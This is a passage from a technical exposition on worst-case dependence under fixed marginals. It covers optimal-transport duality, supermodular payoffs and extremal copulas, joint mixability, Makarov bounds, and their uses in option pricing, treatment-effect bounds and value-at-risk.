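### When the bounds are exact

When the variables take finitely many values, standard linear programming theory shows that the dual value equals the worst-case expected payoff and that both problems have optimal solutions. With continuous variables, we have to check separately whether a worst joint distribution exists, whether the two values agree (strong duality), and whether optimal dual functions exist.

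Kuhn and colleagues prove that a Fréchet ambiguity set is weakly compact whatever its marginals are. That is, every sequence in the set has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set, in the sense that the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges. For any ε > 0, they choose a bounded interval for each of the n variables that misses at most ε/n of its probability. Every joint distribution in the set then puts at most ε outside the box formed by these intervals, so no probability can escape to infinity along the sequence. The limit has the right marginals because the expectation of any bounded continuous function of a single variable is the same for every distribution in the sequence.

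Ambiguity sets that fix only means and variances can lack this property. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a variable equals m or −m with probability 1/(2m²) each, and 0 otherwise. It has mean 0 and variance 1 for every m, but as m grows, its distribution converges to that of the constant 0, which has variance 0 and so lies outside the set.

Weak compactness guarantees a worst joint distribution if the payoff is bounded below and lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity means that the payoff at a point is never higher than the limit of its values along any sequence approaching that point. A bet that loses 1 when U₁ > U₂, and nothing otherwise, is not lower semicontinuous, because its payoff is −1 just below the diagonal of the square but 0 on the diagonal. As the first section showed, copulas can bring its expected payoff arbitrarily close to −1 but cannot reach it. The dual problem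 does have a solution, the constant −1, which never exceeds the payoff.

The most general results on strong duality come from Hans Kellerer's 1984 paper *Duality theorems for marginal problems*. According to *Complete Duality for Martingale Optimal Transport on the Line*, Kellerer showed that, for any non-negative Borel loss of two variables, the worst-case expected loss equals the dual value, and that optimal dual functions exist whenever this value is finite. Practically every function that arises in applications is Borel. The result also covers bounded payoffs of two variables, because subtracting such a payoff from a large enough constant gives a non-negative loss. Côté and Wang use another of Kellerer's results, which gives strong duality for the probability of any Borel event in any number of dimensions.

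*Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (Bartl, Kupper and colleagues, 2017) proves a version for any number of variables that also guarantees that a worst joint distribution exists. The loss must be bounded and upper semicontinuous, or equivalently, the corresponding payoff must be bounded and lower semicontinuous.

The primal and dual values can differ when the payoff is unbounded. *A General Duality Theorem for the Monge–Kantorovich Transport Problem* (2009) gives an example, essentially due to Kellerer, with two uniform variables and a cost to be minimised. The cost is 0 if U₂ < U₁, 1 if they are equal, and infinite if U₂ > U₁. The expected cost is finite only if U₂ never exceeds U₁, and since the two have the same mean, they must then be equal, so the lowest expected cost is 1. But dual functions must satisfy φ₁(x) + φ₂(x − ε) ≤ 0 for every small ε > 0, and averaging this over x as ε shrinks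 to zero shows that their total expectation is at most 0. The paper removes the gap by allowing a plan to leave an arbitrarily small amount of mass unmoved, so that the rest can be shifted down by ε at zero cost. The gap does not arise when the payoff is bounded and depends on two variables.

### Why events are simpler in two dimensions

When we maximise the probability of an event A, the dual functions must add up to at least 1 on A and at least 0 elsewhere. The simplest candidates are indicator functions, which take only the values 0 and 1. In two dimensions, a pair of indicator functions corresponds to sets S and T such that every point of A has u₁ in S or u₂ in T. These sets define the covering strips from the previous section, and they bound the probability of A by the length of S plus the length of T.

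In two dimensions, indicators give as good a bound as any other dual functions. Kuhn and colleagues prove this for a family of events about the distance between two points, and the same idea works more generally. Given any dual functions f₁ and f₂, we can move a constant from one to the other and cap both at 1 so that they lie between 0 and 1, without raising the bound. We then draw a threshold t uniformly from [0,1] and let S be the set where f₁ ≥ t and T the set where f₂ > 1 − t. Since f₁ + f₂ ≥ 1 at any point of A, f₂ must be above 1 − t whenever f₁ is below t. The strips defined by S and T therefore cover A for every t. Averaged over t, the length of S is E[f₁(U₁)] and the length of T is E[f₂(U₂)], so at least one choice of t gives a bound no higher than the original.

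With three variables we would need three thresholds. Each must be uniform on [0,1] to give the correct average lengths, and their sum must never exceed 1, because otherwise a point of A could fall below all three. But the sum of three such uniform variables averages 3/2, so no such thresholds exist.

Three fair coins show that the result itself fails, as well as the proof. Let A be the event that at least two of them land heads. Assigning ½ to heads and 0 to tails for each coin gives a total of at least 1 on A, and hence an upper bound of 3 × ¼ = ¾. This bound is exact: let each of the three pairs be the only two heads with probability ¼, and let all three coins land tails with the remaining ¼. Indicators do worse. If they include heads for only one coin, the other two could land heads and leave that case uncovered, so they must include heads for at least two coins, which gives a bound of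 1. (Including both sides of a single coin also gives 1.)

For some events, the best dual functions take a whole range of values. The previous section gave 2/n as the highest probability that n uniform variables add up to at most 1. The dual functions fᵢ(u) = max{0, 2/n − u} prove this upper bound. Their sum is at least 2 − (u₁ + … + uₙ), which is at least 1 on the event. Each function has expectation 2/n², so the expectations add up to 2/n.

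### The dual as a hedge

We can also interpret dual functions as financial contracts that each depend on only one variable. Suppose that contracts on each supplier's punctuality trade at their expected values. The factory's owner sells one contract for 70 that pays 100 if A is on time, and another for 60 that pays 100 if B is on time, collecting 130 in total. If both suppliers are on time, the factory earns 100 and the owner pays out 200, which leaves 30. If only one is on time, the factory earns nothing and the owner pays out 100, which again leaves 30. If neither is on time, the owner keeps the full 130.

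The owner thus ends up with at least 30 in every case, whatever the dependence. By duality, no set of contracts on single suppliers, traded at their expected values, can guarantee more. The hedge also gives a reason to take the worst-case value seriously as a price, because a buyer who paid 25 for the right to the factory's earnings could use the same contracts to guarantee a profit of at least 5.

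A trader who has sold an option on several assets can hedge with contracts on single assets that together pay at least as much as the option in every outcome. Bartl and colleagues explain that the cheapest such hedge costs as much as the option's highest expected payoff over all joint distributions with the given marginals. Traders can often infer these marginals from the prices of options on each asset, so the expectations in the dual problem are market prices. In the factory example, there may be no market for contracts on a supplier's punctuality. The dual functions would still prove that expected earnings are at least 30, but the owner could not lock in that amount.

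*Model-independent Bounds for Option Prices* (2011) extends this approach to options on one asset's price at several dates. The hedge combines a fixed portfolio of simple options with trading in the asset between those dates, and the paper proves that there is again no duality gap. But it notes that bounds based on marginals alone are usually not tight in practice. Bartl and colleagues make the same point about options on several assets, whose bounds may be no narrower than those that follow from the absence of arbitrage alone. They add to the hedge any traded contracts on combinations of assets, which can narrow the bounds because their prices carry information about the dependence.

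## How the shape of the payoff selects the worst copula

Suppose a factory buys parts from two suppliers. If it needs parts from both, it earns least when they are late together as rarely as possible. If it can run on a part from either, the worst case is that they are late together as often as possible. The worst case depends on how the two inputs interact in the payoff, and for a large class of payoffs this interaction is enough to identify the worst copula without solving a transport problem.

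### Supermodular and submodular payoffs

The earnings of the two factories form a pair of two-by-two tables, shown here side by side.

| | Needs both parts, B late | Needs both parts, B on time | Needs either part, B late | Needs either part, B on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A on time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the factory needs both parts, A arriving on time adds 100 only when B is also on time. If either part is enough, A arriving on time adds 100 only when B is late.

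A function g of two variables is supermodular if

g(x, y) + g(x′, y′) ≥ g(x, y′) + g(x′, y) whenever x < x′ and y < y′,

and submodular if the opposite inequality always holds. The left-hand side adds the cases in which both inputs are low or both are high, and the right-hand side adds the two mixed cases. For the factory that needs both parts, the sums are 100 and 0, so its payoff is supermodular. For the other factory they are 100 and 200, so its payoff is submodular. Meyer and Strulovici (2013), in *The Supermodular Stochastic Ordering*, describe the inputs of a supermodular function as complements. Additive functions are the only ones that are both supermodular and submodular.

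If g is smooth, the difference between the two sides is the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²g/∂x∂y over the rectangle with these four corners. So g is supermodular exactly when its mixed derivative is never negative. The product xy has mixed derivative 1, so it is supermodular. A function f(x + y) of the sum has mixed derivative f″(x + y), so it is supermodular if f is convex and submodular if f is concave. For example, a risk-averse investor's utility from the total value of two assets is submodular. For functions of the difference x − y the sign is reversed, so (x − y)² is submodular. For functions with kinks, we can check the inequality directly. The minimum of x and y is supermodular, and the maximum is submodular because it equals x + y minus the minimum.

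With more than two variables, the inequality must hold for every pair while the others stay fixed. The mixed derivative of x₁x₂x₃ with respect to x₁ and x₂ is x₃, so this product is supermodular when the variables are nonnegative.

### The two-variable result

For every supermodular function of two variables, the comonotonic copula gives the highest expectation and the countermonotonic copula the lowest. For a submodular function, the order is reversed. This holds for any marginals under which the expectations are finite.

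To see why, suppose the joint distribution consists of N equally likely pairs. If it is not comonotonic, it contains two mismatched pairs, (x, y′) and (x′, y) with x < x′ and y < y′. Replacing them with (x, y) and (x′, y′) leaves both marginals unchanged, like the shift of probability in the first section, and cannot lower the expected payoff if g is supermodular. Each such swap reduces the number of mismatches, so after finitely many swaps the distribution is comonotonic. The comonotonic distribution therefore has the highest expected payoff. Swaps in the opposite direction never raise the expected payoff and lead to the countermonotonic distribution, which therefore has the lowest.

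Lorentz (1953), in *An Inequality for Rearrangements*, used these swaps on step functions, then extended the result to general bounded functions by taking a limit. He also proved the converse for continuous payoffs. If the inequality fails at the four corners of some rectangle, we can make X₁ equally likely to be x or x′, and X₂ equally likely to be y or y′. The comonotonic copula then gives a lower expected payoff than the countermonotonic one.

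Tchen (1980), in *Inequalities for Distributions with Given Marginals*, extended the result to dependence between the two extremes. If F and G are joint distribution functions with the same marginals, and G is at least as high as F at every point, then every supermodular function has at least as high an expectation under G as under F. For smooth g, and under conditions that keep the integrals finite, this follows from the formula

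E_G[g] − E_F[g] = ∫∫ (G(x, y) − F(x, y)) ∂²g/∂x∂y dx dy.

Since the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds are the lowest and highest joint distribution functions, they give the two extreme expectations. For the product of two uniform variables, the mixed derivative is 1, so moving from independence to comonotonicity raises the expectation by the average gap between min{u₁, u₂} and u₁u₂, which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

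The extreme values are also easy to calculate, because both copulas depend on a single uniform variable. Vila, Otiniano and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional copula representations and extremal bounds for multivariate statistical functionals*, write the bounds for a supermodular g as

∫₀¹ g(F₁⁻¹(u), F₂⁻¹(1 − u)) du ≤ E[g(X₁, X₂)] ≤ ∫₀¹ g(F₁⁻¹(u), F₂⁻¹(u)) du,

where Fᵢ⁻¹(u) is the value of Xᵢ at percentile u. The table gives the results for variables that are uniform on [0,1].

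| Payoff | Countermonotonic | Independent | Comonotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁u₂ | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| min{u₁, u₂} | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| max{0, u₁ + u₂ − 1} | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| max{u₁, u₂} | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The first three payoffs are supermodular, so their worst case is in the countermonotonic column. The maximum is submodular, and its worst case is in the comonotonic column.

Puccetti and Wang trace the idea to a 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, who proved that the scalar product of two lists of numbers is highest when both are sorted in the same order. Between 1976 and 1980, several authors independently proved versions for random variables. They used different names for the functions involved, including quasi-monotone, superadditive and Δ-monotone. According to Rüschendorf's *Generalized Hoeffding-Fréchet functionals and mass transportation* (2025), this work developed separately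 from the study of optimal transport.

### Comonotonic dependence with many variables

The comonotonic half of the result holds for any number of variables. Write N equally likely outcomes as the rows of a table, with one column for each variable. Take any two rows and put the smaller entry of each column in one row and the larger entry in the other. For instance, (2, 5, 1) and (3, 4, 6) become (2, 4, 1) and (3, 5, 6). This doesn't change the marginals, and if the payoff is supermodular, it cannot lower the two rows' total payoff. Repeating this step sorts every column in the same order.

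The comonotonic copula is therefore worst for every submodular payoff and every supermodular loss, whatever the marginals. The machine that fails only if all three backup parts fail has a supermodular loss, the product of three indicators, so comonotonic dependence gave its highest probability of failure, 0.1. A seller who accepts the best of n bids has a submodular payoff. If the bids are uniform on [0,1], the seller expects n/(n + 1) when they are independent but only ½ when they are comonotonic.

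If the payoff is submodular in the uncertain quantities for every available action, the comonotonic copula is worst for all the actions. The decision-maker can then maximise the expected payoff under that one joint distribution instead of finding the worst copula for each action.

But we have to check the condition for each pair of variables. Vila and colleagues instead require a single difference across all n variables to be non-negative, and they use this to state the comonotonic upper bound for every n. The two conditions agree for two variables but not for three. The maximum of three uniform variables satisfies their condition, yet its expectation is ½ under the comonotonic copula and ¾ under independence, so the comonotonic value is not an upper bound.

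For variables that take finitely many values, Meyer and Strulovici show that one joint distribution gives at least as high an expectation as another for every supermodular function exactly when a sequence of simple moves turns the second distribution into the first. Each move fixes all but two of the variables and shifts probability from the two mixed corners of a small rectangle to its low-low and high-high corners. Such a move cannot lower the expectation of a supermodular function. They prove the converse by duality, since supermodularity amounts to one linear inequality for each possible move.

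For two variables, this ordering is the same as Tchen's comparison of joint distribution functions. With three or more, it is stricter, because even if one distribution gives a higher probability both that all the variables are below any chosen levels and that all are above them, some supermodular function may still have a lower expectation under it.

### Why the opposite extreme breaks down

With three or more variables, supermodular payoffs generally have no common worst copula. For three uniform variables, the payoffs u₁u₂, u₁u₃ and u₂u₃ are all supermodular, and each reaches its lowest expectation, 1/6, only if its two variables are countermonotonic. A copula that was worst for all three payoffs would have to make every pair countermonotonic, which is impossible for continuous variables.

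The conflict remains even if the payoffs treat all the variables alike. Suppose three variables each take the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probability 1/5. The table shows two couplings, each with five equally likely outcomes.

| First coupling | Sum | Product | Second coupling | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 4) | 6 | 0 | (0, 3, 4) | 7 | 0 |
| (1, 4, 1) | 6 | 4 | (1, 1, 2) | 4 | 2 |
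| (2, 1, 3) | 6 | 6 | (2, 2, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| (3, 3, 0) | 6 | 0 | (3, 4, 0) | 7 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 2) | 6 | 0 | (4, 0, 3) | 7 | 0 |

The product and the square of the sum are both supermodular here, but moving from the first coupling to the second raises the expected square of the sum from 36 to 37.6 and lowers the expected product from 2 to 1.2.

No coupling minimises both the expected square of the sum and the expected product. The expected square is lowest only if the sum is always 6. Two variables can then never be zero together, because the third is at most 4. Exactly one variable is therefore zero with probability 3/5. With probability 2/5, all three are positive whole numbers that add to 6, and their product is at least 1 × 1 × 4 = 4. The expected product is therefore at least 1.6, which is more than the second coupling gives. Puccetti and Wang report the same conflict between the product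 and the variance of the sum for continuous uniform variables.

Some exceptional marginals, such as those of the three machine parts, allow every pair of variables to be countermonotonic. A common worst copula does exist for these marginals, because pairwise countermonotonicity gives the lowest expectation of every supermodular function.

Even for a single payoff, the worst case can be hard to compute. Chen and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Agrawal and others that finding the highest expected cost is NP-hard when the cost is increasing and submodular in many variables, each equal to 0 or 1. This means no algorithm can find it efficiently for every such cost unless P = NP. Finding the lowest expected cost only requires sorting, since the comonotonic copula attains it.

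### Joint mixes

If the payoff depends only on the sum of the variables, we can look for a dependence that keeps the sum as close to constant as possible. A joint mix is a dependence under which the sum equals a constant k with probability 1. When the variables have finite expectations, k is the sum of those expectations.

A joint mix is worst for every payoff f(X₁ + … + Xₙ) with f convex. By Jensen's inequality, the expected payoff is at least f(k), where k is the sum of the means, and a joint mix attains this bound because its sum always equals k. The same joint mix is therefore worst for the square of the sum and for max{0, X₁ + … + Xₙ − c} at every level c, though not necessarily for the product.

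Three uniform variables can always add up to 3/2. Let U₁ = U be uniform on [0,1], and set

- U₂ = 1 − 2U and U₃ = U + ½ if U < ½;
- U₂ = 2 − 2U and U₃ = U − ½ if U ≥ ½.

If U is 0.2, for example, the three values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and if U is 0.8, they are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. U₂ is uniform because it runs through the whole interval at a constant rate on each half of U's range. U₃ is uniform because it swaps the two halves of the interval. Puccetti and Wang credit Gaffke and Rüschendorf with showing in 1981 that sets of uniform variables can have a constant sum.

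Pollsters face the same problem when they want to draw exactly k people, each with a prescribed probability of selection. The selection indicators must then form a joint mix. The circle construction from the section on events provides one, because every point on the circle lies in exactly k arcs when the arcs have a total length of k.

Making each variable countermonotonic with the sum of the others is a weaker form of balance than a joint mix, and it doesn't guarantee the smallest expected excess. For example, (U, U, 1 − U) is balanced in this weaker sense, and its sum is 1 + U. The expected amount by which the sum exceeds 3/2 is 3/8 under comonotonic dependence, about 0.20 under independence, 1/8 for (U, U, 1 − U) and 0 for the joint mix. Changing how one variable moves with the other two can't lower the 1/8, because each variable is already countermonotonic with the sum of the others.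 We have to change two variables at once to reach the joint mix.

Puccetti and Wang call a dependence Σ-countermonotonic if the sum of every group of the variables is countermonotonic with the sum of the rest. They prove that every Fréchet set contains such a dependence and that every joint mix is Σ-countermonotonic. The example shows that a Σ-countermonotonic dependence need not be the worst.

Not all marginals allow a joint mix; the next section gives conditions. When no joint mix exists, a single dependence may still give the lowest expectation for every convex function of the sum. *Current Open Questions in Complete Mixability* (2014) notes that earlier work used joint mixability to characterise the smallest sum in this sense when the marginals have monotone densities. In other cases, as Puccetti and Wang point out, no such dependence exists, and the worst copula then depends on the convex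 function we choose.

### The price of a basket option

A call option on a single asset gives its holder the right to buy the asset at a fixed strike price K, so it pays max{0, S − K} if the asset is worth S at expiry. A call on a basket of n assets pays max{0, S₁ + … + Sₙ − K}. Suppose for simplicity that interest rates are zero and that an option's price is its expected payoff. Raising the strike of a single-asset call by a small amount h then lowers its price by about h times the probability that the asset finishes above the strike. The prices of single-asset calls at all strikes therefore determine each asset's marginal distribution, but not how the assets depend on one another.

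The basket payoff is a convex function of a sum, so it is supermodular. Comonotonic dependence therefore gives the highest price, which is the worst case for the seller. With two assets, countermonotonic dependence gives the lowest price, which is the worst case for the buyer.

Let S₁ be uniform between 80 and 120, and S₂ uniform between 60 and 140, and let the strike be 200. If both assets increase with a common uniform variable U, their total is 140 + 120U and the option is worth 15. If S₂ decreases with U instead, the total is 220 − 40U and the option is worth 5. Under independence it is worth about 10.83.

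Single-asset options enforce both bounds. For the upper one, buy a call on each asset with a strike of 100. These cost 5 and 10, and together they always pay at least as much as the basket option, because

max{0, S₁ + S₂ − 200} ≤ max{0, S₁ − 100} + max{0, S₂ − 100}.

A trader who could sell the basket option for 16 would therefore lock in a profit of at least 1. The strikes add up to 200 and lie at the same percentile of their assets' distributions, the median. Under comonotonic dependence both assets finish above their strikes or neither does, so the two sides are equal. The same method works for n assets with continuous, strictly increasing distribution functions. We choose the percentile at which the individual strikes sum to K, then add the prices of the n calls.

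The lower bound comes from buying the strike-100 call on S₂ for 10 and selling a put on S₁ with the same strike for 5. A put pays the amount by which the asset falls short of the strike. This position costs 5 and never pays more than the basket option. If the basket option sold for 4, a trader could buy it and take the opposite side of the position, again locking in a profit of at least 1.

With more than two assets, the lower bound has no general formula. By Jensen's inequality, the price is at least max{0, E[S₁] + … + E[Sₙ] − K}. A joint mix, which is a dependence structure that makes the sum constant, attains this value at every strike when one exists. For example, three assets that are each uniform between 80 and 120 can be made dependent so that their sum is always 300, and a basket call with strike 300 is then worth zero. The highest possible price of this call is 15, and its price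 under independence is about 8.13.

Stop-loss cover has the same payoff, since it pays the amount by which total claims exceed a fixed level. It is most expensive when the claims are comonotonic, and the insurer can calculate that maximum cost from the individual claim distributions.

### Payoffs of mixed shape

Some payoffs are supermodular in certain pairs of variables and submodular in others. For example, a call on S₁ + S₂ − S₃ is supermodular in S₁ and S₂ but submodular in either of them paired with S₃. If we use −S₃ as the third variable, the payoff is supermodular in every pair, so the option is most expensive when S₁ and S₂ are comonotonic and S₃ moves in the opposite direction. This change of sign works whenever the variables split into two groups such that the payoff is supermodular in pairs within a group and submodular in pairs across the groups.

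Other payoffs satisfy the supermodular inequality on some rectangles and violate it on others, even for a single pair of variables. Suppose a loss of 1 occurs when U₁ + U₂ ≥ t, where the variables are uniform and t is between 1 and 2. The inequality holds strictly on a rectangle if only the high-high corner reaches the threshold, and fails if every corner except the low-low one does.

At t = 1.5, the loss has probability 0 under the countermonotonic copula, 1/8 under independence and 1/4 under the comonotonic copula. A worst-case copula sets U₂ = 1.5 − U₁ when U₁ is at least 0.5 and keeps both variables below 0.5 otherwise, which raises the probability to 1/2. No copula can exceed this, because the sum can reach 1.5 only if U₁ is at least 0.5, which happens with probability 1/2.

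Rüschendorf describes the same structure for two variables with any marginals. The worst copula is countermonotonic in an upper part of the two distributions, and the threshold t determines where that part begins. If t is 1.2, the upper part begins at 0.2 and the worst-case probability is 0.8, whereas the copula that was worst for 1.5 gives a probability of only 0.5 at this threshold. So a decision that changes the threshold, such as adding to a reserve, also changes the dependence that the decision-maker has to guard against.

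The worst case for the payoff (|u₁ − u₂| − d)² is even more sensitive to d. If two uniform variables can be coupled so that they are always exactly d apart, the worst-case expectation is zero. The comonotonic copula achieves this for d = 0. Swapping the two halves of the interval achieves it for d = ½, and swapping the first quarter with the second and the third with the fourth achieves it for d = ¼.

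If U₁ and U₂ are always a distance d apart, values of U₁ below d must be paired with values of U₂ between d and 2d, and vice versa. These pairs use up everything below 2d, and the same argument then applies to the next stretch of length 2d. A constant positive distance is therefore possible only if stretches of length 2d fill the interval exactly, so d must be 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. *The exact Spearman rho-footrule region via optimal transport* (2026) treats this as a generalised form of mixing and notes that the constant need not be unique, whereas the expectations fix the constant sum of a joint mix. For other values of d, the worst-case expectation is positive, and finding it requires solving the transport problem.

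## Sums, thresholds and quantiles

An insurer with a fixed reserve wants to know how likely total claims are to reach it. This probability is the expected value of a loss that equals 1 if total claims reach the reserve and 0 otherwise, so finding its worst case is again a transport problem. This loss is generally neither supermodular nor submodular, so the comonotonic copula need not be the worst.

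### Why perfect positive dependence is not the worst

In the previous section's example, two uniform variables add up to at least 1.5 with probability 1/8 under independence, 1/4 under comonotonicity and 1/2 under the worst copula. That copula sets U₂ = 1.5 − U₁ whenever U₁ is at least 0.5.

Comonotonic variables reach the threshold of 1.5 only when both are at least 0.75, and their sum then averages 1.75. The excess doesn't increase the loss, which is 1 whether the sum is 1.5 or 2. The worst copula pairs a high value with a moderate one, such as 0.95 with 0.55, so that the sum is exactly 1.5. With the same marginals, the sum then reaches the threshold twice as often.

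Comparing averages also proves that no copula does better, and this proof extends to more variables. Let p be the probability that the sum is at least t. On that event, U₁ and U₂ each average at most 1 − p/2, the average over the top share p of their distribution, so the sum averages at most 2 − p. The sum also averages at least t there, so p is at most 2 − t. For t between 1 and 2, a copula of the kind just described attains this bound.

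| Threshold | Independent | Comonotonic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At a threshold of 1.8, assuming independence can understate the probability tenfold, and even assuming comonotonicity can understate it by half.

### The Makarov and Rüschendorf bounds

Let X and Y have distribution functions F and G, and split a threshold z into x + y. If X ≤ x and Y ≤ y, then X + Y ≤ z. Conversely, if X + Y ≤ z, then X ≤ x or Y ≤ y. The Fréchet inequalities for these two events therefore give

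F(x) + G(y) − 1 ≤ P(X + Y ≤ z) ≤ F(x) + G(y).

This holds for every split, so we can choose the best one on each side:

max{0, sup [F(x) + G(y) − 1]} ≤ P(X + Y ≤ z) ≤ min{1, inf [F(x) + G(y)]},

where the supremum and infimum run over all x and y with x + y = z. Makarov and Rüschendorf proved these bounds independently in 1982, in answer to a question of Andrei Kolmogorov's.

These bounds are the best possible for a single threshold. The worst copula is again countermonotonic in the upper part of both distributions. That part begins at the percentile equal to the lower bound at z, or just above it if no copula attains the bound. *Distributionally robust goal-reaching optimization in the presence of background risk* (Chi, Xu and Zhuang, 2021) applies the same result to an investor whose wealth X must cover Y, the sum of a goal and an uncertain bill. If Y has a continuous distribution, the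 lowest possible probability of success is the largest value of P(Y ≤ z) − P(X ≤ z) over all z.

Textbooks differ on whether some joint distribution attains the bounds on P(X + Y ≤ z). *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) shows that the upper bound is always attainable, and that the lower bound is too if at least one variable is discrete. For two variables U₁ and U₂ uniform on [0, 1] and z = 1, the lower bound is 0, but no copula attains it, because the sum would then always exceed 1 and could not have mean 1. The countermonotonic copula makes the sum exactly 1, so P(U₁ + U₂ < 1) is 0 while P(U₁ + U₂ ≤ 1) is 1. That copula therefore illustrates the worst case only if the adverse event includes a sum exactly equal to the threshold.

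It is also a mistake to read the lower bound, taken at all thresholds together, as a possible distribution of the sum. For two uniform variables it is z − 1 between 1 and 2, the distribution function of a variable with mean 1.5, whereas the sum has mean 1 under every dependence. Chaudhary and Khandelwal (2026), in *Sums of two dependent uniform random variables*, work out how the thresholds compete. The sum S can reach 1 with probability 1, or 1.5 with probability 1/2, but these two probabilities never add up to more than 1. More generally, for any η between 0 and 1,

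P(S ≥ 2η) + P(S ≥ 1 + η) ≤ 2(1 − η).

This is because S ≥ 2η requires at least one variable to be at least η, and S ≥ 1 + η requires both to be at least η. Chaudhary and Khandelwal derive a similar inequality for every finite set of thresholds. They prove that a distribution on [0, 2] with mean 1 is a possible distribution of S exactly when it satisfies all these inequalities.

The problem is easier with more variables. Mao, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Sums of Standard Uniform Random Variables*, proved that three or more uniform variables can have a sum with a given distribution whenever no convex function has a higher expectation under that distribution than under the comonotonic sum. For two variables this condition is not sufficient. A sum that equals 0.6 or 1.4 with equal probability satisfies it, but no copula produces such a sum, because at η = 0.3 the left-hand side of the inequality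 is 1 + 0.5 and the right-hand side is only 1.4.

### Who benefits from a treatment

A clinical trial reveals only the marginals of the response with treatment, Y₁, and without it, Y₀. The effect Δ = Y₁ − Y₀ is the sum of Y₁ and −Y₀, so the Makarov bounds apply to it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) credits Heckman, Smith and Clements with early bounds of this type, and Fan and Park brought the Makarov bounds themselves into the field in 2010. If Y₀ is continuous,

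sup max{0, F₁(y) − F₀(y − δ)} ≤ P(Δ ≤ δ) ≤ 1 + inf min{0, F₁(y) − F₀(y − δ)},

where the supremum and infimum run over all y.

Zhang and Richardson work through an example in which each patient scores 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the score measures how severe the symptoms are.

| Score | Share without treatment | Share with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The average score falls from 1.2 to 0.5. These data show only that the treatment helps between 40% and 70% of patients and harms between 0% and 30%.

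The share who go from severe symptoms to none is at least 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2. Fan and Park's formula gives a lower bound of 0 because it leaves out the probability that Y₀ equals y − δ exactly. Replacing F₀(y − δ) with P(Y₀ < y − δ) corrects the formula. Zhang and Richardson show that the uncorrected bounds are still valid, so studies that applied them to discrete outcomes may have reported intervals that are wider than necessary.

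Intervals from real data can be very wide. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates that between 28 and 96 per cent of borrowers benefit from the treatment. The paper also gives results under rank invariance, the assumption that borrowers would keep the same rank with and without the treatment. This assumption amounts to comonotonicity and replaces the interval with a single figure. The width of the interval shows how much of that precision comes from the assumption. Adjusting for borrowers' characteristics can narrow the interval without assuming rank invariance, and so can restrictions such as requiring that the treatment never harms, which a later section covers.

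As with sums, the bounds hold for one value of δ at a time. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) warns that the bounding curves are not possible distributions of the effect. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) described finding the full set of possible distributions as an open problem. Chaudhary and Khandelwal's theorem solves this problem when both responses are uniform on [0,1], because 1 − Y₀ is then uniform too.

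### When a sum can stay constant

With three or more variables, splitting the threshold still gives valid bounds, but they are often too loose. For three uniform variables and a threshold of 2.4, every split gives an upper bound of at least 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 on the probability that the sum reaches the threshold. The averaging argument lowers this bound to 0.4, because the sum averages at most 3(1 − p/2) over an event of probability p, and this must be at least 2.4. To attain 0.4, we have to couple the top 40 per cent of each variable so that the three always add up to 2.4. This coupling is a joint mix of three variables uniform on [0.6, 1], which we get by rescaling the construction in the previous section.

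Marginals that allow a joint mix are called jointly mixable. A single distribution is n-completely mixable if n variables with that distribution can have a constant sum.

Suppose that Xᵢ ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ and that the constant sum is k, the sum of the means. When Xᵢ is close to bᵢ, the other variables are at least at their minimum values, so k must be at least bᵢ plus those minimums. By the same argument from the other end, k can be at most aᵢ plus the other variables' maximums. No variable may range so widely that the others cannot offset it. *Current Open Questions in Complete Mixability* lists the main cases in which the answer is known:

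- If the densities are all increasing or all decreasing, these two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. For uniform variables they require that the longest interval be no longer than the others combined.
- Normal variables are jointly mixable exactly when the largest standard deviation is no more than the sum of the others.
- A distribution with a symmetric, single-peaked density is n-completely mixable for every n ≥ 2, and one with a concave density for every n ≥ 3.
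- A distribution on [a, b] is n-completely mixable if its density never falls below 3/(n(b − a)).

Two variables with density 2(1 − x) on [0,1] cannot have a constant sum. Each has mean 1/3, so the sum would have to be 2/3, and either variable alone can exceed that. Three such variables can have a constant sum, but Mohammed notes that there is still no general test for whether three or more variables can.

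Côté and Wang use the uniform case to find the exact highest probability that a weighted sum of uniform variables is at most s. For n unweighted p-values, this is 2s/n, capped at 1, so the probability that their average is at most a can be as high as 2a. A researcher who combines p-values by averaging them must therefore double the average to get a p-value that is valid under any dependence.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

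Banks usually choose a probability and calculate the corresponding loss threshold. The 99 per cent value-at-risk is the amount that a loss exceeds with probability 1 per cent. The financial industry has used it widely since the mid-1990s to decide how much capital to hold. The worst-case value-at-risk over all dependences is the highest level that the total loss can reach with probability 1 per cent. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes.

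The worst-case expected shortfall of the total is the sum of the separate expected shortfalls. Over any event of probability 1 per cent, each loss averages at most its own expected shortfall, so the total averages at most the sum of the shortfalls. Comonotonic losses attain this limit because they all have their worst 1 per cent in the same outcomes.

This sum is also an upper bound on the worst-case value-at-risk. If the total is at least v on an event of probability 1 per cent, its average on that event is at least v. According to *Current Open Questions in Complete Mixability*, the bound equals the worst-case value-at-risk exactly when the upper tails of the losses are jointly mixable. In the worst case, all the losses are then in their worst 1 per cent together, but they offset one another there so that the total is constant.

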